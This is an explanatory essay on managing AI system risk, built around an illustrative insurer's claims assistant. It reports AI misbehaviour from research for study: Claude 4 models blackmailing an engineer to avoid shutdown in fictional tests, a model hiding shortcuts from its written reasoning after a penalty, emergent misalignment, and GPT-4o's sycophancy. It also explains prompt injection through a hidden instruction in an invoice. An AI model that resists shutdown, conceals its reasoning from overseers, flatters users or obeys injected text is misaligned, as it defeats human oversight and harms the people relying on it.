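# Managing the risk of AI systems when behaviour is uncertain and people trust the output

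## What risk, defects and trust mean for an AI system

AI risk management means working out how an AI system could do harm, judging how likely and how serious that harm would be, and taking steps to reduce it. Most of its methods come from older fields such as safety engineering, finance and the management of ordinary software. Some work better than others for AI, because a system built on a trained model can behave in ways its makers neither wrote nor foresaw, and because the harm often depends on whether somebody believes the output and acts on it.

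An insurer uses an AI assistant to decide 100,000 claims a month. The insurer and all its figures are invented for illustration. The assistant reads the claim form, the policy and supporting papers such as repair invoices, then approves or refuses the claim and gives a short reason. Staff review its decisions and can overturn them. The insurer bought the system from another company. That company is the provider (the organisation that builds an AI system), and the insurer is the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The assistant could cost the insurer money by approving fraudulent claims, but the main harm is wrongly refusing valid ones. The claimant then gets nothing, perhaps after a fire, and may never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

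### Defects and model faults

Ordinary software carries out instructions that people wrote. A defect is a way the software departs from its specification that an engineer can trace to code, configuration or design. Suppose the insurer's intake program should accept claims filed up to 30 days after an accident, but a programmer typed "less than 30" where the rule required "30 or less". The program then rejects every claim filed on day 30. An engineer can find the line, change it and test day 30 again. Some defects are harder to find because they appear only when two programs run in a certain order, but their cause is still in the code or the design.

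No such line exists for most of what a trained model does. The claims assistant runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with what followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. They choose the data, the goal and the procedure, but do not write a rule for water damage.

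Unwanted behaviour can enter the same way. If many of the fraudulent claims in the insurer's past files have handwritten invoices, a model trained on those files may learn to treat handwriting as a reason to refuse a claim, and so refuse honest customers of small garages. This is a model fault, which means unwanted behaviour that a model learned in training and that no single line of code causes. It is harder to correct than a line of code because the parameters that produce it also help produce behaviour the insurer wants to keep.

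A language model can also give different answers to the same input. At each step it produces a score for every possible next fragment of text, and software converts the scores into probabilities, usually with the formula p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T). Here z(i) is the score of fragment i, the sum runs over all fragments, and T is a setting called temperature. The software then draws one fragment at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If "approve" has a probability of 0.9 and "refuse" 0.1 at the point where the text states the decision, ten submissions of the same claim will produce one refusal on average.

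Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring fragment, and many systems can run in a mode that always picks it. Even then, the answers may differ because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can slightly change the result. That order can vary with the other requests on the same hardware, and when two fragments have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is picked. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as when a model rejects every handwritten invoice.

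### Risk, controls and uncertainty

Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that build or use AI, uses nearly the same definition. The simplest calculation multiplies the two parts. If one of the insurer's decisions in 100 is a wrong refusal, which amounts to 1,000 wrong refusals a month, and the customer loses $2,000 on average each time, the expected harm to customers is $2 million a month. This calculation doesn't distinguish between a thousand small losses and one ruinous loss, which can have the same total.

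A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. Staff review makes a wrong refusal less likely to reach the customer, and a fast appeal reduces the harm if one does. Suppose reviewers detect 600 of the 1,000 wrong refusals. Their catch rate is 60%, and the other 400 are escaped errors, which pass every check and take effect. The $800,000 of expected harm from these errors is the residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are in place. NIST wants providers to document residual risk because it falls directly on users and affected people.

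These calculations assume a known error rate. Uncertainty means not being able to reliably estimate the likelihood or severity of a harm. NIST notes that failure to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. Uncertainty has at least three sources, which call for different remedies.

Chance variation remains even when the rate is known. With a true rate of exactly 1% and independent decisions, the monthly count of wrong refusals has a standard deviation of about 31 (the square root of 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), so most months would fall in a narrow range, between roughly 940 and 1,060. But a model fault affects all similar claims together, so the decisions are not independent, and a month with many handwritten invoices could fall far outside that range.

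More evidence can reduce uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. The insurer may have tested the assistant on only 20 claims written in Portuguese, and so have little idea how often it wrongly refuses them. Collecting and checking several hundred more would give the insurer a better estimate.

There are also possibilities that nobody has listed. Garages might start to write their invoices with AI tools, and the assistant might treat the new style as a sign of fraud. Old claims would not reveal this, however many there were, and no tester would look for it. It helps if the insurer can notice surprises of any kind and stop the system. Once an employee thinks of the invoice problem, it becomes missing knowledge, and the insurer can begin to test for it.

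### The risk management cycle

The International Organization for Standardization sets out the usual procedure in ISO 31000, its general guideline on risk management, last revised in 2018. The insurer first sets the scope, context and criteria. It decides which system it is examining, who could suffer harm and how much risk it would tolerate, preferably before it sees any results that might tempt it to change that limit. In the identification step, it lists what could go wrong, why, and with what consequences. In analysis, it estimates the likelihood and severity of each item, taking account of the controls already in place. In evaluation, it compares those estimates with its criteria and decides whether to act.

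ISO calls the step of reducing risk "treatment". The insurer could remove a cause of harm, make the harm less likely or less severe, share the loss through a contract, drop the activity, or knowingly keep the risk. Monitoring and review continue throughout, because estimates go out of date and controls weaken, and the organisation uses the findings to revisit earlier steps. ISO also asks organisations to consult the people concerned and keep written records throughout the process.

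This cycle is not specific to AI and still works when the system contains a trained model, but identifying and analysing risks becomes harder. NIST notes that risks measured in the laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, and that a provider and a deployer may measure risk differently. It also asks for a baseline of human performance where a system replaces human decisions. An insurer that never recorded how often its own staff wrongly refused claims cannot tell whether the assistant has made wrongful refusals more or less common.

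### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The number of wrong refusals that reach customers depends partly on how reviewers treat the assistant's output. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them in a situation where they could be harmed. This definition follows *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people use automation badly. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whether or not the person trusts it.

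Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance, especially when the system is too complex or the situation too unexpected for anyone to understand the automation fully. Other pressures also affect reliance, so a reviewer with 40 seconds for each file may accept the assistant's refusals without trusting them, and a reviewer who trusts the assistant may still check every invoice because a manager insists. Reliance can also be partial, as when a reviewer reads the evidence on large claims but only the assistant's summary on small ones. Lee and See call inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the rejection of capable automation "disuse", and the same review team can do both.

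Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the properties of the system that would justify trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) ties it to a "contract", a stated or implied expectation about behaviour. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can meet that expectation. On this account, we have to specify a contract before we can judge whether the claims assistant is trustworthy. One contract is to decide small water-damage claims correctly, and another is to treat customers alike whatever their origin.

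People can trust an AI system that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, it came from something else, such as a polished screen design. This matters even for a good system, because reviewers who trust the assistant because of its screen design will keep trusting it after a bad update. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand, would drop after such an update.

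The claims case does not fully fit these definitions. For Jacovi and colleagues, trust requires that the person perceives a risk to themselves. In their example of credit scoring, a loan officer risks a default and an applicant risks an unfair refusal. The insurer's reviewer loses little by passing a wrong refusal, while the customer loses a great deal and usually has no say in whether to use the assistant. The reviewer's attitude may hardly count as trust, but the reviewer's reliance on the assistant still does the damage. That is a good reason to record what reviewers do as well as ask how much they trust the system. The vocabulary is also unsettled. A systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) lists appropriate trust, warranted trust, justified trust and appropriate reliance among its keywords.

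### NIST on traditional software and on people

In Appendix B of its framework, NIST lists the risks it considers new or increased compared with traditional software. Several concern data. Training data may misrepresent the setting in which the system will work, or become outdated. The "ground truth", the correct answer against which to judge an output, may not exist or may be unavailable. The insurer has this last problem because its archive records what earlier staff decided, and some of those decisions were wrong.

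Other entries concern how hard AI systems are to predict and test. Changes during training can fundamentally alter performance. Failures are harder to predict in large pre-trained models, which learn from broad data before being adapted to a task. Testing standards are underdeveloped, it is hard to determine what to test, and in all but the simplest cases documentation falls short of the standard expected of traditional software. AI systems may also need more frequent maintenance because of drift, a change over time in the inputs, the world or the model that affects how well a system performs. The list also includes opacity, privacy and the environmental impact of computing.

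NIST neither measures nor ranks these differences, so the appendix is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how much AI differs from other software. The phrase "new or increased" also covers differences of degree. NIST calls AI risks "in many ways unique" in the executive summary, but says elsewhere in the framework that AI shares many privacy, security and energy concerns with other software. It also notes that models sit inside more traditional applications. A wrong refusal at the insurer might come from a fault in the model or an ordinary defect in the program that fetches the customer's policy, and the customer could not tell which.

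In Appendix C, on human-AI interaction, NIST asks organisations to define who decides and who oversees, in arrangements ranging from fully manual to fully autonomous. A system may decide alone, defer to an expert, or offer an additional opinion. Where the claims assistant falls in that range depends on its reviewers' habits. They formally hold the final decision, but if they approve everything, the assistant in effect decides alone. NIST adds that people interpret the same output differently, and that combining people with AI has mixed results. In some conditions, such as judgements based on perception, the AI can amplify human bias, making joint decisions more biased than those of either alone, but well-organised teams can outperform both.

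In the appendix, NIST identifies questions that were still open in 2023. It calls for more study of how much power and incentive people have to challenge AI output, and suggests collecting data on how often, and why, they overrule it. The appendix does not mention automation bias by name, which is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, but elsewhere in the framework NIST warns that people may assume AI works well in all settings.

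NIST is now replacing the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on NIST's web edition of the framework. On December 9, 2026, NIST released a draft successor for public comment, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence" (NIST, 2026). Federal agencies now use the term more broadly than the name suggests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, applies it in its guidance for examiners to everyday systems for credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service (OCC, 2026). The draft keeps the first version's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

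## Why a model fault is harder to repair than a software defect

Engineers usually repair software in six steps. Somebody reports a problem, and an engineer reproduces it, locates the cause, writes a patch, tests it and releases a new version. The insurer's intake program, which wrongly rejects claims filed on day 30, is easy to repair this way.

A customer complains about a rejected claim. An engineer enters a test claim with the same dates and gets the same result, as anyone running that version would. The engineer then runs the program one instruction at a time, finds the faulty comparison and corrects it. Next, the engineer writes an automatic test that files claims on days 29, 30 and 31, and runs it with all the older tests to check that the change broke nothing else, a practice called regression testing. The corrected program goes out with a new version number, so users can tell whether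 their copy still has the defect.

The assistant's habit of refusing claims with handwritten invoices has to go through the same steps, and each of them is harder.

### Reporting, reproducing and locating a model fault

A claimant who is wrongly refused sees one decision and a plausible reason for it, such as an invoice that does not support the amount claimed. Only someone who compares many of these refusals could notice that they have handwriting in common.

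Even then, it may be unclear whom to tell. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the researchers who look for such flaws did not know which reporting channels existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the product the user reached it through and the user's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a person who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to notify each company. Better administration could solve much of this, and Longpre and colleagues built a shared form that can send one report to several recipients.

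A model fault can be hard to reproduce. When an engineer resubmits the refused claim, the assistant may approve it, because the software draws the words of each answer at random. If the fault leads to a refusal one time in ten, ten attempts have a 65% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.9^10), and it takes 29 attempts to reach 95%. Even if the assistant refused the claim every time, that would not prove that handwriting was the reason. To establish that, the engineer has to compare refusal rates over many pairs of claims that differ only in whether the invoice is typed or handwritten.

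Next the engineer has to locate the cause. The provider can inspect every parameter of its model, but nobody can yet read the parameters as a programmer reads code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes two obstacles. The first is that a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, contributes to several features of the computation, and which ones depends on the context. The second arises when researchers re-express the neurons as cleaner components. The network passes information between these components through a channel too narrow to keep them all separate, so strong connections appear between components that never act together on real text. These connections appear to serve a purpose but are useless or harmful. Turner and colleagues studied them in a single-layer model, far simpler than any an insurer would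 buy.

Researchers can sometimes trace a fault to its source. *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of early results from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes one such case. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, correctly answered all 129 questions in a test with two possible answers to each. When the researchers added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They traced the drop to an internal "refusal" feature that kept the model from attending to the correct answer, and suppressing that feature brought accuracy back up to 93%. They had picked this behaviour because it is easy to trigger and measure. Both are harder with a prejudice against handwriting that is spread over thousands of different claims.

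Some researchers expect this step to get much easier. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that the field misread the early evidence of tangled networks, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, engineers would understand far more of the model, but they would still have to work out which neurons produced a particular refusal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that recent incidents, including AI systems breaking into real computer systems, have created a growing need for this kind of root-cause analysis, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted effort towards it.

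### Retraining as a patch

Because there is no line of code to correct, the provider will usually try more training. It could collect handwritten invoices, label each with the correct decision and train the model until it reproduces those decisions. This may fix the assistant's behaviour on those invoices but leave the wider bias in place. It may also change other behaviour unintentionally.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such repair at Anthropic in unusual detail. In tests built on fictional dilemmas, the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes taken harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally encouraged this behaviour or had merely failed to prevent it. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted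 of conversations, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act. They needed a series of retraining experiments to support this diagnosis of the training data.

The researchers first tried the obvious fix, training on near-copies of the test. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%. But training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that used other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet in unfamiliar situations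 it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, looked much less like the test but produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. For the insurer, passing a regression test made of handwritten invoices like those used in the retraining would therefore be poor evidence of a repair. The provider should also test photographed receipts, invoices in unusual layouts and other documents that the retraining did not include.

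More recent results are mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, among them deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the faults while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits over several turns of conversation and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In December 2026, however, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already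 measure, whereas a model's character is a broad trait that no single benchmark captures. The handwriting fault would be closer to the faults Chen and colleagues studied once somebody had described it and built a test for it.

Training can also change behaviour it was not meant to change. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI later found that further training on a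 few hundred harmless examples could reverse the damage. These results are a reason to run regression tests on subjects unrelated to a patch, although neither study involved repairing a product.

A patch may even remove the evidence of a fault and leave the fault in place. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have greatly overestimated the repair. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise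 what a model writes in its reasoning. The insurer's provider could make the same mistake by penalising refusals that mention handwriting, which might only teach the assistant to give a different reason for refusing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, went wrong after passing most of its checks. OpenAI trains such updates partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

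The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The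 company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and went ahead.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and this quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

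The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on users' approval, and OpenAI had just trained the model to win more of that approval. Only the expert testers, who judged the answers by other standards, sensed a problem. OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention to them, and has committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

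OpenAI fixed the problem with a rollback before it had a firm diagnosis. Days later, it still called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Rollback is especially valuable for trained models because an engineer can restore the previous version without locating the fault.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A deployer whose assistant changed without notice would have had no reason to test it again. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

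### SQL injection and prompt injection

Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't fix a weakness that every version shares. The best-known example is prompt injection. Security specialists often compare it with SQL injection, an older problem that, unlike prompt injection, has a complete technical fix.

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the insurer's website looks up claims by surname and builds each query by pasting whatever the customer typed into the middle of a command. Someone who types SQL instead of a name could then change what the command does, and perhaps read other people's claims. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. With a parameterised query, the program gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately, as a value for the blank. The database then treats whatever the customer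 types as a name to look for, never as part of the command.

The claims assistant has a weakness that looks much the same. It receives the provider's instructions and the claimant's papers as one stretch of text. A dishonest claimant could submit an invoice containing a hidden instruction to approve the claim, and the assistant might obey it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that the similarity is misleading. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. It has no separate place for instructions, so an equivalent of the parameterised query would have no separation to enforce.

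Developers can train a model to give its instructions priority, mark the invoice as data, or scan incoming documents for signs of an attack. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C regards them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. Filters that block known phrases are especially weak, since an attacker can reword the message in endless ways. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be, and advises organisations to treat it as a residual risk. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

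This conclusion depends on how current models work, and a future design that processed instructions and data separately would weaken it. The conclusion also applies more to the model than to the whole system, because ordinary code can still limit what a deceived assistant can do, for example by denying it access to payments.

### The dispute over CVE numbers

When researchers find a security flaw in ordinary software, the flaw usually gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Scanning tools identify which version of a program a company runs and look up the CVE numbers listed for that version, and many organisations require their staff to fix numbered flaws within a set time. A similar catalogue of model faults could, in principle, warn every company that uses a faulty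 model.

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. They first imagined a number for gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters in training, because attackers can craft inputs that make the resulting models misclassify things. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor is responsible for fixing it, and no list records which products depend on it. The flaw scored 10.0 for severity, the maximum, because the usual scoring method assumes a reasonable worst case and gradient descent might train the model that steers a car. With no known fix, the entry would stay open indefinitely. The flaw seemed to qualify under the CVE catalogue's written rules, but several staff at the institute's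 CERT Coordination Center, one of the bodies that assign the numbers, thought it belonged in a separate list of general weaknesses.

Numbering individual trained models looked more practical. The example was two publicly available image detectors that fail to notice a person wearing a T-shirt with a certain pattern. A trained model has a definite version, and a warning about it can include specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras. However, every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every release would have had an open entry. Spring and colleagues also worried that researchers might stop sharing models if they saw a number as a black mark. They made no firm recommendation for or against either scheme, but thought that bringing security staff and machine-learning researchers into contact would help.

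CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, addresses the same difficulty by asking what people should do about a reported flaw when no good patch exists. Patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem, and they can be expensive or make the model perform worse. CSET therefore wants disclosures to focus on reducing harm and to inform the organisations that use a system as well as its vendor. It expects more of the responsibility for security to fall on users. In the claims case, the user would be the insurer, which did not train the model and may not be able to retrain it.

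The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, objects to assigning CVE numbers to models. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for a CVE number. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for a number to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA believes that almost no reported model flaw meets either condition. For instance, machine-learning systems in general are susceptible to misleading inputs, so an entry for each model would only repeat what is already known. NVIDIA allows one exception. If an attacker has poisoned a model's training data so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, the model has a distinct fault in an identifiable file.

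NVIDIA is persuasive about weaknesses that all models share, but less so when it argues that a model which gives an unwanted output is still working as designed because it "applies its parameters as trained". One could say the same of the assistant that refuses handwritten invoices, and users of that version would still want to know about the refusals. Much of the disagreement is about whether an entry exists to get something patched or to warn users. An entry with no patch is clutter for the first purpose, but users need the warning more urgently when no patch is available.

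Some AI vendors exclude certain model faults from the security reports they accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors on reports of security flaws. Of these vendors, 36% had no public reporting channel, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Among the policies that mentioned such problems, every one that covered unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection and 4 excluded them. Three accepted reports of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and 8 excluded them. Only 1 accepted reports of hallucination, in which a model makes things up, and 6 excluded them. The numbers are small, but the vendors' reasons for the exclusions closely match the steps of repair. Five vendors objected that certain problems cannot be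 reproduced consistently, and two that they cannot be patched. More often, vendors said that the behaviour was expected or that nobody had shown a security impact.

Most of these policies accept reports of prompt injection, which suggests that a vendor will take reports of a fault it cannot fully fix if the consequences are serious enough. Wrongful refusals would probably not qualify, however serious they are for the claimant. CVE numbers cover security, and Spring and colleagues expressly left fairness out of their study. Longpre and colleagues use a wider term, "flaw", which includes violations of safety policies and other undesirable effects that involve no attacker. That term would cover a report about handwritten invoices and many of the failures that reach the public. Piao and colleagues compared the vendors' policies with 320 recorded AI incidents and found that the policies dealt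 mostly with technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned harmful content.

### Ordinary defects and working rollbacks

The difference between model faults and software defects can be exaggerated, because much of an AI system is ordinary software. NVIDIA argues that the real vulnerabilities are in that software. For example, some file formats for storing models allow an attacker to run malicious code when a program loads the file, and converting the model to a safe format removes the danger. The CVE system already handles such cases easily. NVIDIA gives no count, so the proportion of AI failures that come from ordinary code remains unknown.

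Even the handwriting fault might be a software defect. Suppose the program that scans incoming papers expects a standard page layout and cuts off the bottom of anything else. Handwritten invoices would then reach the assistant without their totals, and it would correctly reject them as incomplete. The refusals would look the same to the claimant, but an engineer could trace them to the scanning program and fix it in an afternoon. It makes sense to check the surrounding code before paying for retraining.

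Ordinary software can also be slow to repair. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, yet attacks peaked around 2010, and David C notes that it took a decade of breaches and leaks before safer defaults made the problem rare on websites. Each program could be fixed completely, but many owners had not applied the fix. A vendor can also sometimes patch a model as it would other software. Spring and colleagues found a 2019 CVE entry for a flaw in Face ID, Apple's face-recognition system, that Apple resolved by improving the machine-learning models. Apple published no details, so outsiders could not judge how complete the repair was.

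A model fault is most like a software defect when rollback can remove it. Rollback worked for GPT-4o, and it will work for the insurer on a fault that an update introduced, if the provider still has an acceptable earlier version. But the assistant may have learned the handwriting fault from the insurer's old files in its first training. Every version would then have the fault, and the insurer would have to go back to human decisions while the provider retrains the model. Either way, customers the assistant has already turned down remain unpaid until the insurer finds their claims and decides them again.

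## Estimating how often a system will fail

Before the insurer switches a retrained assistant back on, it needs to know how often the new version will go wrong. Suppose it runs the new version on 3,000 past claims that specialists have carefully decided again. The assistant wrongly refuses 30 of them, or 1%. None of these is a serious error, which the insurer defines as a wrong refusal that costs a customer $50,000 or more. These figures are illustrative.

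### No serious errors in 3,000 tests

Let p be the probability that the assistant makes a serious error on a claim picked at random. It avoids one on a single claim with probability 1 − p, and on n independent claims with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. The usual method is to find the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

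(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

With 3,000 tests the bound is 0.1%, which at 100,000 claims a month allows 100 serious errors. At $50,000 each, they would cost customers $5 million a month, more than twice the $2 million calculated earlier for wrong refusals of average size. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. The bound means only that an assistant with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 tests without a serious error.

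Ten times as many clean tests lower the bound tenfold. To show that serious errors happen no more than once a month, the insurer would need 300,000 clean tests. A computer could run them quickly, but somebody has to work out the right decision on every claim. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. One serious error among the original 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 158 a month.

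In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They calculated that, for this observer, the probability of the program running for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has a 50% chance of running for another t₀. The same formula can be applied to claims instead of hours. After 3,000 tests without a serious error, the assistant has a 50% chance of getting through the next 3,000 claims, about a day's work, without one, and a 3% chance of getting through the month. An observer with good reasons to expect a reliable system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and very little from the test.

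### Error bars

The 30 ordinary wrong refusals are enough for a conventional margin of error. The standard error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.18 percentage points here. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the measured rate, so the insurer should expect between 640 and 1,360 wrong refusals a month.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this kind of statistics to language model evaluations, so that researchers can tell how precise a score is and test whether one model is really better than another. Comparisons are more precise when both models are tested on the same questions. Suppose the insurer's old version wrongly refused 30 of the 3,000 claims and the new version wrongly refused 20. If the two versions had decided different claims, the difference of 10 would have a standard error of about 7 and could easily be chance.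 If they decided the same claims and both wrongly refused the same 18, they differ on only 14 claims, with the old version wrong on 12 and the new version wrong on 2. The standard error is then less than 4, and the improvement is probably real.

The standard formula for the margin of error is unreliable when the error rate is near zero. With no errors it gives a margin of zero, as if 3,000 tests had proved the assistant perfect, and with one error the interval includes negative rates. The author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against error bars of that kind. It also asks authors to state which source of variation their error bars cover. An error bar that covers only the choice of claims leaves out other sources, such as mistakes by the specialists who decided the right answers.

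Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoid estimates of zero by adding half a failure to the number of failures and one to the number of trials. If 3,000 tests produce no serious errors, the estimated rate is 0.017%, or 17 a month for the insurer. This is a reasonable single figure for planning, but the same test can't rule out 100 a month.

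### When the calculation misleads

The 3,000 claims count as 3,000 tests only if the insurer drew each one separately. Suppose staff had instead taken 300 claims and written ten versions of each, changing the names and amounts. If the assistant treats all ten versions alike, the insurer has in effect run 300 tests, and the bound on serious errors rises to 1%, or 1,000 a month. If results within a group are only partly related, a common approximation is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between its results. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 545 separate ones.

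Because the assistant's answers vary, it may decide a claim correctly once and wrongly the next time. The insurer can still get a fair estimate of the overall failure rate by running each of 3,000 randomly drawn claims once, since this samples both claims and answers. If it ran 300 claims ten times each, the insurer would learn more about those 300 but less about all the others. The test has to use the same settings as the live system, including the temperature.

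Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. They note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. The insurer's old claims may include hardly any in Portuguese and no invoices written with AI tools. Adding difficult claims would be a good way to find faults, but the failure rate on the enlarged set would no longer estimate the rate in use unless the insurer weighted each type of claim by how often it occurs.

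A test result also applies only to the version tested. Most mathematical models of software reliability assume that repairs work, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable this can make the program. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The insurer therefore can't carry over the 0.1% bound after an update. The GPT-4o episode showed that an update can change behaviour a great deal even when its makers consider it subtle.

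### Replaying real conversations

To make their tests resemble real use, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the new model was in use, they applied the same checks to real traffic and compared the results.

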